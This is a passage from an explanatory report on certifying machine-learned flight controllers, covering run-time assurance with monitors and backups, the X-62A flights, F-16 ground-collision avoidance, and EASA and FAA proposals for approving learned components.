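Testing can't cover a learned policy's inputs either. The basic policy that Saj and colleagues flew takes 32 successive observations of 22 numbers each, or 704 numbers. Trying every combination of just two values for each number would take about 10²¹² tests. A fixed law with a long memory also has too many combinations to test, but engineers can use its equations to predict what it does between the tested points. They usually can't do this for a large network.

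### Learning when to intervene

Unlike a fixed limit, which has to suit every flight, a learned monitor could recognise patterns that come before trouble. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor trained on simulated flights to warn test pilots of future limit violations. The monitor uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold from a separate set of examples. The method can keep the rate of missed warnings below a chosen figure, provided real flights resemble those examples. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) used a similar method to restrain a learned controller in an F-16 simulation.

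Such guarantees are much weaker than civil aviation needs for catastrophic failures. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses 1 percent of them, it misses one every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the usual limit for such failures. A learned monitor could provide an extra warning but would be a poor choice as the only protection.

### Machine learning aboard the X-62A

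The best-known flights of learned controllers used the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested Guardrails. The 21 flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

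In an article published by the US Air Force, Kohler calls this the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. NASA had flown neural networks in flight controls more than 15 years earlier, but those networks helped a human pilot, whereas the networks on the X-62A chose the manoeuvres.

Two pilots stayed aboard and could disconnect the software, but Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had an automatic system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. None of these accounts gives the number of trips during the 21 flights, so they don't show how often the learned controllers needed stopping.

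The safety trips also made development faster. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the software daily and reloaded it onto the aircraft overnight. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety-trip system with letting a team fly updated software within hours. On a civil aircraft, changing flight-critical software would normally require repeating part of the verification. The Air Force could use barely proven software with the monitor because test pilots were aboard and had enough height to recover.

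### The parts of run-time assurance

The safety trips are an example of run-time assurance, which bounds a complex controller instead of proving it safe. ASTM F3269, a 2017 industry standard, describes this architecture. It originally covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

The complex controller flies the aircraft most of the time. Engineers assume it could produce any command at any moment, so they don't have to know how it works. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the states from which a simple backup can recover. If it is, a switch gives control to the backup, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Another check screens the sensor data, since bad data could cause the monitor to give a wrong result.

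*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned controller as proposing actions, with only conditional authority over the physical system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that run-time assurance needs both a backup and a rule for switching to it, so an alarm alone doesn't qualify.

To see how engineers might set the switching rule, take a helicopter sinking at 10 metres per second, with a backup that can slow the descent at 3 metres per second squared. The monitor, switch and rotor together take half a second to respond, and the height reading may be wrong by 2 metres. The backup has to take over at a height of at least

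10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 3) + 2 = 5 + 16.7 + 2 ≈ 24 metres

This assumes that the sink rate stays constant during the half-second delay, but a faulty controller could be increasing it. If the controller accelerates the descent at 2 metres per second squared, the helicopter is sinking at 11 metres per second when the backup takes effect, and the safe switching height rises to about 27 metres. If the switch is still set at 24 metres and the height error is at its worst, the helicopter would hit the ground at about 4.5 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the complex controller could give during the delay.

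The backup also needs enough control travel left when it takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets the switching angle below the angle at which the backup would be using all its control. For example, a backup that applies 4 percent of its available control per degree of tilt reaches its limit at 25 degrees, so the switch has to come earlier, perhaps at 20 degrees.

Some designs adjust the complex controller's commands instead of replacing them. In an X-62A simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied the barrier condition described earlier to a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers developed their limiter on a simpler model and had to tune it to avoid violations on the more detailed one. Singletary and colleagues later flew Guardrails on the real aircraft, but they used it to limit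 a human pilot, so those flights don't show how well it would bound a learned controller.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built a complete system and tested it on two machines. They ran a neural controller in one isolated part of a computer chip, and a monitor and a simple backup controller in another. The neural controller had no direct connection to the motors, so all its commands had to go through the part containing the monitor and backup.

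The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. Its network had only 769 parameters. The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into one index. When the index was below 1, the backup could recover the pendulum, so the network could stay in control.

A simplified index, with invented figures, might be

I = (tilt/10)² + (rate/50)²

with tilt in degrees and rate in degrees per second. A rod tilted by 8 degrees and falling at 20 degrees per second gives 0.8, so the network keeps control. At the same tilt but 40 degrees per second, the index is 1.28, and the backup takes over. In the real system, the network got control back only when the index fell below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might have kept handing the pendulum back and forth.

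When Nesti and colleagues pushed the pendulum hard, the network brought it close to instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum before the network took over again. They did not include the prediction that the helicopter example requires, and they acknowledge that one wrong command could in theory take the pendulum past recovery before the monitor reacts. This never happened in their tests. They checked the edge of the recoverable region in simulation and found no unrecoverable states inside it, though such sampling can't rule them out. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

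The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that used a laser scanner to drive down a corridor. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor.

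These are useful demonstrations of the switch, though the paper includes no failure rate over many trials. Three of the researchers also have ties to the company that makes the isolation software. The rover had an easy backup because it is safe once it stops, while a helicopter that stops in the air still has to hold a hover.

### A late intervention in service

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system uses fixed rules rather than a learned component, but it shows how a bounded intervention works in regular service. Singletary and colleagues explain that flying into the ground was the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and that hard manoeuvres can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

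The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to avoid the ground. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene, and the pilot can override it.

Acting late makes sense for a fighter that often dives towards the ground on purpose. At 250 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, an aircraft sinks at about 86 metres per second. A 5 g pull-up uses about 96 metres of height and a half-second delay adds 43, so the system could activate as low as about 140 metres. With an extra three-second margin, it would activate at about 400 metres and interrupt every pilot who had planned to pull out at 300. Pilots who often met such nuisance activations would probably switch the system off and lose its protection.

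Because the system acts late, it leaves little room for error. A 50-metre error in the terrain data would use up more than a third of the height in this example.

The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In a well-known 2016 case, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. This is unusually clear evidence of a save because the unconscious pilot couldn't have recovered the aircraft in time, whereas in other cases a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The record strongly supports automatic intervention in this role. But it comes from an aircraft that can nearly always pull up hard, so it is weaker evidence for using automatic intervention in a low, slow helicopter.

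### Does a proven monitor make the learned part harmless?

If a learned controller heads for a dangerous limit once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it once in every ten million such events, the result is one accident in a billion hours, which is normally acceptable even for a catastrophic failure. This argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, examined run-time assurance and still concluded that certification methods need significant advances.

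A monitor can only act on hazards that it measures. Guardrails, for example, had no limit to prevent the rapid loss of speed mentioned earlier. The oscillating policy tested by Saj and colleagues had a typical error of 11 centimetres, and in training a run counted as a crash only when the error exceeded 60 centimetres. A monitor with the same boundary would probably have let it continue. On a helicopter, a learned controller could shake the rotor at a harmful frequency while speed, bank and torque all stayed within limits.

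Engineers can add measurements, but they have to know which ones matter. Before the Bell 525 accident, nobody had identified the combination of rotor vibration, pilot and control law that destroyed the prototype. A monitor designed then might well have missed it.

The argument also fails if the backup can't recover from the aircraft's present state. In the switching example, the backup slowed the descent at 3 metres per second squared. At low rotor speed it might manage only 1, which would raise the switching height from 24 to 57 metres. A monitor that did not account for rotor speed and switched at 24 metres could let the helicopter hit the ground at about 8 metres per second.

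Switching earlier solves this at altitude but interferes with landing. For a gentle landing at 2 metres per second, the original rule gives a switching height of 3.7 metres, more than half of it to cover the height error, so the backup would interrupt every landing just before touchdown. A more accurate height sensor would lower this height. Designers could also relax the rule for landings, but the relaxed rule would then apply where the backup has the least room to recover.

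The switch itself can also cause harm. The backup may respond differently to the stick, or start with commands that don't match those of the controller it replaces. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School and a safety pilot on the X-62A flights, told The Air Current that a safety trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be getting worse at first. Gray is an expert who was expecting trips, whereas a private pilot might fight the recovery. If the system hands control to the pilot after the switch, the safety case also depends on the pilot's reaction, which nobody can verify as they would a simple control law.

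These risks make the learned controller's own reliability important again. In the example above, the backup takes over once in 100 hours. If one takeover in 10,000 leads to an accident because it upsets the aircraft or startles the pilot, the accident rate is one per million hours, a thousand times the usual limit. Making the monitor more sensitive would add takeovers and could raise that rate. Training the network to need fewer takeovers would help, but the applicant would then have to show how often the network goes wrong, which run-time assurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

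A monitor is most convincing when the learned part has little authority, the sensors measure the hazards directly and the aircraft has plenty of height. A network that makes small corrections to smooth the ride in cruise could meet all three conditions. A network that helps with landing after an engine failure is much harder to bound, because the rotor is losing energy and there may be no second attempt. Yet a pilot might need the computer's help most in that landing.

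## How regulators propose to approve learned components

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are working out how to approve learned components, but neither has a finished method for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The main obstacle is the detailed guidance on how an applicant shows that a system meets the basic regulations. The regulations themselves require a system to do its job and its failures to be acceptably rare, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, treats them as adequate for trained networks too.

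### Where the chain of requirements breaks

In conventional software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they are simple enough to code. "Hold the bank angle in gusts" becomes a permitted error, then a rule for how hard to correct it, then a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace this chain in either direction to check why any line is there. With a trained network, the chain stops at the training data. The FAA points out that the lowest-level requirements are then the network itself, which may have thousands of weights.

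*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study of neural networks in aviation, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A frozen network is still deterministic, but training on a different sample of data would have produced different weights for the same requirement.

Coverage tests also lose most of their value. A network's code is largely multiplication and addition in a loop, so a single input can run nearly all of it. But a network with 32 neurons that can each be on or off has up to 2³² patterns, or about 4.3 billion, and a single input tests only one of them. Failure analysis is harder too, because engineers normally list the ways a part can go wrong, and the FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

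*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, run-time monitoring and architectural restrictions each met only some of the objectives.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA proposes learning assurance for learned components, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. The applicant justifies the data and the training process rather than each weight, then shows that the network works on cases not used in training.

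This depends on the operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which the learned part has to work. For a learned helicopter stabiliser, the ODD might give ranges for airspeed, weight, balance, altitude, temperature, wind and rotor speed, and list the sensors that must be working. EASA also defines an operational domain for the whole system, which can be wider. For example, a helicopter may have approval to fly at night while one of its networks works only by day, so something has to switch that network off at dusk. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats these domains as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace an output to the requirement that produced it, but the applicant can show that the output arose within the declared conditions.

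Development follows a W-shaped process made of two Vs. The first V covers the design, from data requirements to a trained and checked model. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the second V covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly.

A hypothetical system illustrates the steps. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE engineers for the FAA, describes an aircraft that would keep itself on the runway centre line after touchdown. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and the flight management system and autopilot use the estimates to steer.

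Developers first specify which conditions the data must include, how many examples of each are needed, and how accurate the labels must be. The GE study used public images from a flight simulator, showing one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. Developers then divide the data into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's weights and the validation data to make choices such as the network's size, and they leave the test data untouched until the end. The GE study used 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images.

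The developer then trains the model and checks it. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error score of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on all four conditions reduced the night score to 15.7, still four to six times that network's score in the other conditions. A developer with this result could collect more night images or exclude night from the ODD, but keeping night in the ODD and reporting only the average score would hide the poor night performance.

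The size of the test set also limits the error rate the developer can claim. Even if the network had made no dangerous errors on the 26,396 test images, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 8,800 at 95 percent confidence. That bound assumes the images are independent, but frames taken a second apart on one simulated runway are far from independent.

Developers also have to check robustness, meaning that small disturbances to the input don't cause large errors. Paul and colleagues identified two ways the network itself could fail. The images could contain common noise or distortion that the training data lacked, or they could drift away from the training conditions.

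The second V is necessary because the network installed on the aircraft may differ slightly from the one developers trained. Suppose the weights lie between −2 and 2, and the aircraft's chip stores each one in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Rounding can shift a weight by up to about 0.008. In a neuron with 128 inputs, none larger than 1, these shifts usually mostly cancel and change the weighted sum by around 0.05, but in the worst case they change it by 1. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests on the converted network and check that it always produces its output in time.

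For flight control, the hardest step may be collecting the data. If the ODD has eight quantities and developers divide each into ten bands, there are 100 million combinations. One second of flight in each would take nearly 28,000 hours, about nine times what Bell had flown in the 525 by March 2026, so most of the data would have to come from simulation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for the ODD but so far has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

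A learned envelope protector matters most at the edge of the flight envelope, or just beyond it after a gust, where test pilots can safely collect the least data. If its operational design domain (ODD) ended at the approved envelope, the protector would be outside that domain just when the pilot needed it.

### EASA's levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have and how much harm a failure could do. The levels below follow the summary of its latest concept paper.

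| Level | What the system does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the system, and no decision depends on it |
| 1A | Sharpens what the user perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions that serve the user's goal | Can override at any moment |
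| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and exchanges information with the user | Can override at any moment |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Supervises from a distance and can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Nothing, because no human is involved |

In a paper prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes Level 2 as automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. It warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human's role has to be workable, with suitable training, alerts and means of override and recovery.

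### What EASA has proposed so far

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The first notice does not specify what the rules for helicopters would require.

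The first notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA left reinforcement learning for later, although it produced most of the learned controllers described in the previous section. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not permit learning in operation in certified environments. That would rule out a controller that learns in the air, like the one that flew the Cessna Citation, but developers could retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change.

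EASA (2026) then released the proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, a non-binding document that explores future rules. The second issue, from March 2024, covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The new one adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that draw conclusions from explicitly stored knowledge).

This definition distinguishes symbolic AI from an ordinary program, in which engineers write the rules into the code. The distinction may matter for Skyryse's "Deterministic Expert AI". If its rules are written into the code, as the public description suggests, the conventional software standards should be enough. If it uses a reasoning engine to derive conclusions from expert knowledge, EASA would probably want more than those standards.

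The concept paper also includes an idea called net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. This reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, which is where it would be most useful for learned flight control.

The notice was open for comment for three months, until February 2026, and the concept paper until 12 August. EASA's September paper still presented both as proposals and didn't include the second notice in its list of recent work. EASA's publication page for the concept paper has only the proposed version and the comment form. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050.

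### The joint industry standard

Applicants would also need an accepted means of compliance. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE has been writing one for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, adopts the W-shaped process and relies on DO-178C and DO-254 for the underlying conventional software and hardware.

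EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025. That month, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page for the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft.

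The same page lists a separate analysis of the gaps between ED-324 and what reinforcement learning needs, due in June 2027, so the first edition evidently won't be enough for reinforcement learning. Supporting information and worked use cases are due the same month, so early applicants may have the standard for six months before they have the material that explains it.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's roadmap divides systems by whether they still change in service, and has no counterpart to EASA's levels. "Learned AI" is fixed before it enters service, so the FAA can assess each version like any other design. "Learning AI" keeps changing in operation, so the applicant would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a lower-priority research topic, and in 2024 expected it to remain one for more than three years.

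For learned systems, the FAA wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with experimental aircraft and small drones. It handles early projects through confidential issue papers, as it does for fly-by-wire helicopters. The roadmap suggested that the FAA and other regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029. It set early 2026 as the date for the first papers setting out stable policy for particular uses, and gave no date for formal advisory circulars.

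The FAA and NASA are also exploring a different kind of argument for approval, based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the developers have correctly understood what the system should do. Correctness means that the system does it in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything the system does beyond its intended job is acceptable. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. A learned stabiliser could do its intended job of holding attitude perfectly while moving the actuators in a way that slowly wears out the rotor.

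Paul and colleagues first used this approach on a function whose failure would have only minor effects, then chose the runway system as a harder case. They conclude that the approach is a strong foundation but needs further work before it is robust and practical at different levels of criticality and autonomy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, is less encouraging. After reviewing existing verification methods, it calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI, better ways to handle uncertainty in trained models, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project behind it ended in September 2024, so it doesn't reflect EASA's later proposals.

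### Where a learned stabiliser or protector would fit

A learned stabiliser or envelope protector doesn't clearly fit any one of EASA's levels. Assigning a level requires interpretation, and EASA might disagree with the level its definitions seem to imply.

The stabiliser looks like Level 2A because it acts automatically to serve the pilot's goal and the pilot can override it. The pilot can clearly do so in a helicopter with control rods, where the network might command 10 percent of the control travel and the pilot can overpower it by hand.

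With full-authority fly-by-wire, it is less clear that the pilot can override the network. If the network turns stick movements into rotor commands, moving the stick changes the network's input but doesn't override its output. If the network responds wrongly to a forward push, the pilot can't lower the nose by pushing. The pilot also can't check individual commands, because a control law that runs 100 times a second sends 50 of them in the half second that an alert pilot might need to react. To override the network, the pilot would need a separate way to switch to a control law that doesn't use it, and enough time to make the switch.

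A learned protector with a hard limit fits worse. A hard limit is meant to prevent the human from overriding it, but at Level 2 the human can override the system at any moment, and Level 3A also lets the human step in. Level 3B seems to be the only remaining option, but descriptions of it differ. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes it as a system that the human cannot override, which suits the protector. In the newer summary, Level 3B involves no human at all, which doesn't suit a protector that exists only because a human is flying.

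The scale seems designed for systems in which people hand tasks over to the machine and then supervise it. A protector instead supervises the human. EASA's latest concept paper includes an independent "operational oversight system" that takes the place of a human supervisor at Level 3, but that system oversees the AI, not the pilot.

EASA could classify the protector by its own function alone. Nobody can intervene in that function, so the protector would be Level 3B and outside the November 2025 proposal. Or EASA could consider the whole aircraft, where the pilot still decides nearly everything, and classify the protector as Level 2 with an exception. The first approach seems better because a pilot who controls the route, speed and height still can't stop a protector from wrongly refusing a pull-up, and human oversight is supposed to deal with that kind of error.

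A soft limit would fit Level 2 much more easily, because the pilot can push through it. Designers might also try to avoid the problem by having a network only estimate the limit, as in the V-22 work, while a fixed control law enforces it. That design might not count as Level 1, even though the network only supplies information. If the fixed law always acts on the estimate, a wrong estimate stops the pilot just as surely as a wrong decision would. The GE study supports this reading. Its network only estimates position and heading, yet Paul and colleagues treat the system as Level 2 if a human can override the autopilot and Level 3B if nobody can.

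They also assume that a failure could be catastrophic in both cases, so an override doesn't automatically lower the required assurance. That seems right for an aircraft about to leave a runway at speed.

The FAA would approach the protector differently. In its roadmap, the FAA treats the relationship between people and automation as a human factors issue, not an AI issue, unless AI brings risks that other automation doesn't have. On that view, a hard bank limit of 45 degrees restricts the pilot equally whether engineers wrote it or a network learned it. The FAA could apply the same kind of special condition it wrote for the 525, and assess the network separately.

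That division is clearer and doesn't force the protector into an unsuitable category. But the FAA's exception could still apply, because an override is more useful when the pilot can't predict what the computer will refuse. Pilots can memorise a written limit of 45 degrees and plan around it, but a learned component might set the limit at 45 degrees on one flight and 38 on another, for reasons nobody can explain in the cockpit.

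### What a target of one in a billion would require

The three main positions on learned components in critical flight functions are to exclude them, to allow them with a verified monitor, and to allow them on direct evidence that they are safe.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the most restrictive view. It told Halldale that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority" and cautioned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. It also objects to systems that nobody can inspect after an accident, and that objection doesn't depend on its interest in keeping pilots in charge. EASA and the FAA are also cautious, with EASA initially limiting criticality and the FAA preferring minor functions, but both agencies regard this as a starting point.

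Even if a learned component is kept out of critical functions, an applicant still has to show that it can't cause a catastrophe indirectly. If a network that trims the helicopter for a smoother ride goes badly wrong once in 1,000 hours, no more than one in a million of those failures may end in a catastrophe. Nobody could demonstrate that pilots recover that reliably, so the protection has to be physical or built into simple software, for example by limiting the network's control travel so that even its worst command is harmless. The applicant would also have to show that pilots can manage when the network is switched off.

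The best objection to this position is that it may lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a learned protector prevented five accidents per million flight hours and caused one in ten million. It would save 50 aircraft for each one it destroyed, but its rate of catastrophic failure would be 100 times the usual limit. EASA's net safety benefit would not help, because it excludes catastrophic failures. That exclusion is reasonable while the benefits are estimates, since a manufacturer can easily overestimate how many accidents its product will prevent. The exclusion would be harder to defend if years of service had shown the benefit.

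Run-time assurance, the monitor and backup described in the previous section, could allow learned components in critical functions. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why an aircraft should not use the backup all the time if the backup can guarantee safe flight. An applicant needs a good reason to use the learned component, such as lower workload or a smoother ride, because it adds risk each time control switches between it and the backup. The FAA also asks how to establish that the monitor's model is correct and how much confidence to place in the backup.

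Existing guidance comes close to allowing this arrangement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that conventional assurance has worked for selected learned applications up to level C. A level C learned controller checked by a level A conventional monitor would fit the pairing that ARP4754B allows for independent functions. But the controller and monitor would have to be independent, and they often need the same airspeed and attitude sensors.

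For a learned envelope protector, the monitor would also have to prevent the network from refusing a manoeuvre that the pilot needs, as well as keep the aircraft within a fixed outer limit. Engineers could let the network choose a bank limit only between 45 and 60 degrees. At 120 knots, the pilot could then always turn within a radius of about 390 metres, and the network would decide only whether to allow a tighter turn, down to about 225 metres. This restriction would limit both the effect of the network's mistakes and its usefulness.

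Direct evidence is the most ambitious option. An applicant would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight, to show with 95 percent confidence, by testing alone, that a component fails no more than once in a billion hours. A thousand computers that each simulate flight at 100 times normal speed would take about three and a half years, which is expensive but possible. However, the result would apply only to the simulated helicopter. If the simulator left out a dangerous motion, as happened with the AW609 and the Bell 525, three billion simulated hours would not reveal it.

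Adding copies of the network doesn't solve this problem. If all three perception units in the GE design run the same network, darkness that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in the others.

Formal proof is more promising for flight control than for camera-based systems. A stabiliser or protector works with speeds, angles and rotor speed, so engineers can state a property such as "never command more nose-down movement when load factor is below 0.5". For a small network, a program may be able to prove this for every input in a given range, including combinations that no test would cover. It is harder to state what a proof should establish for a camera-based system, because nobody can define exactly what a runway looks like in pixels.

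To meet the limit of one fatal accident in a billion hours, the applicant would still have to show that the proven property is the right one, that the mathematical model matches the helicopter, and that the helicopter almost never leaves the proven range undetected. If undetected excursions happen once in a million hours and one in 100 is fatal, the accident rate is one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. A fixed monitor could detect many of these excursions, so even an applicant with a strong proof would probably want one.
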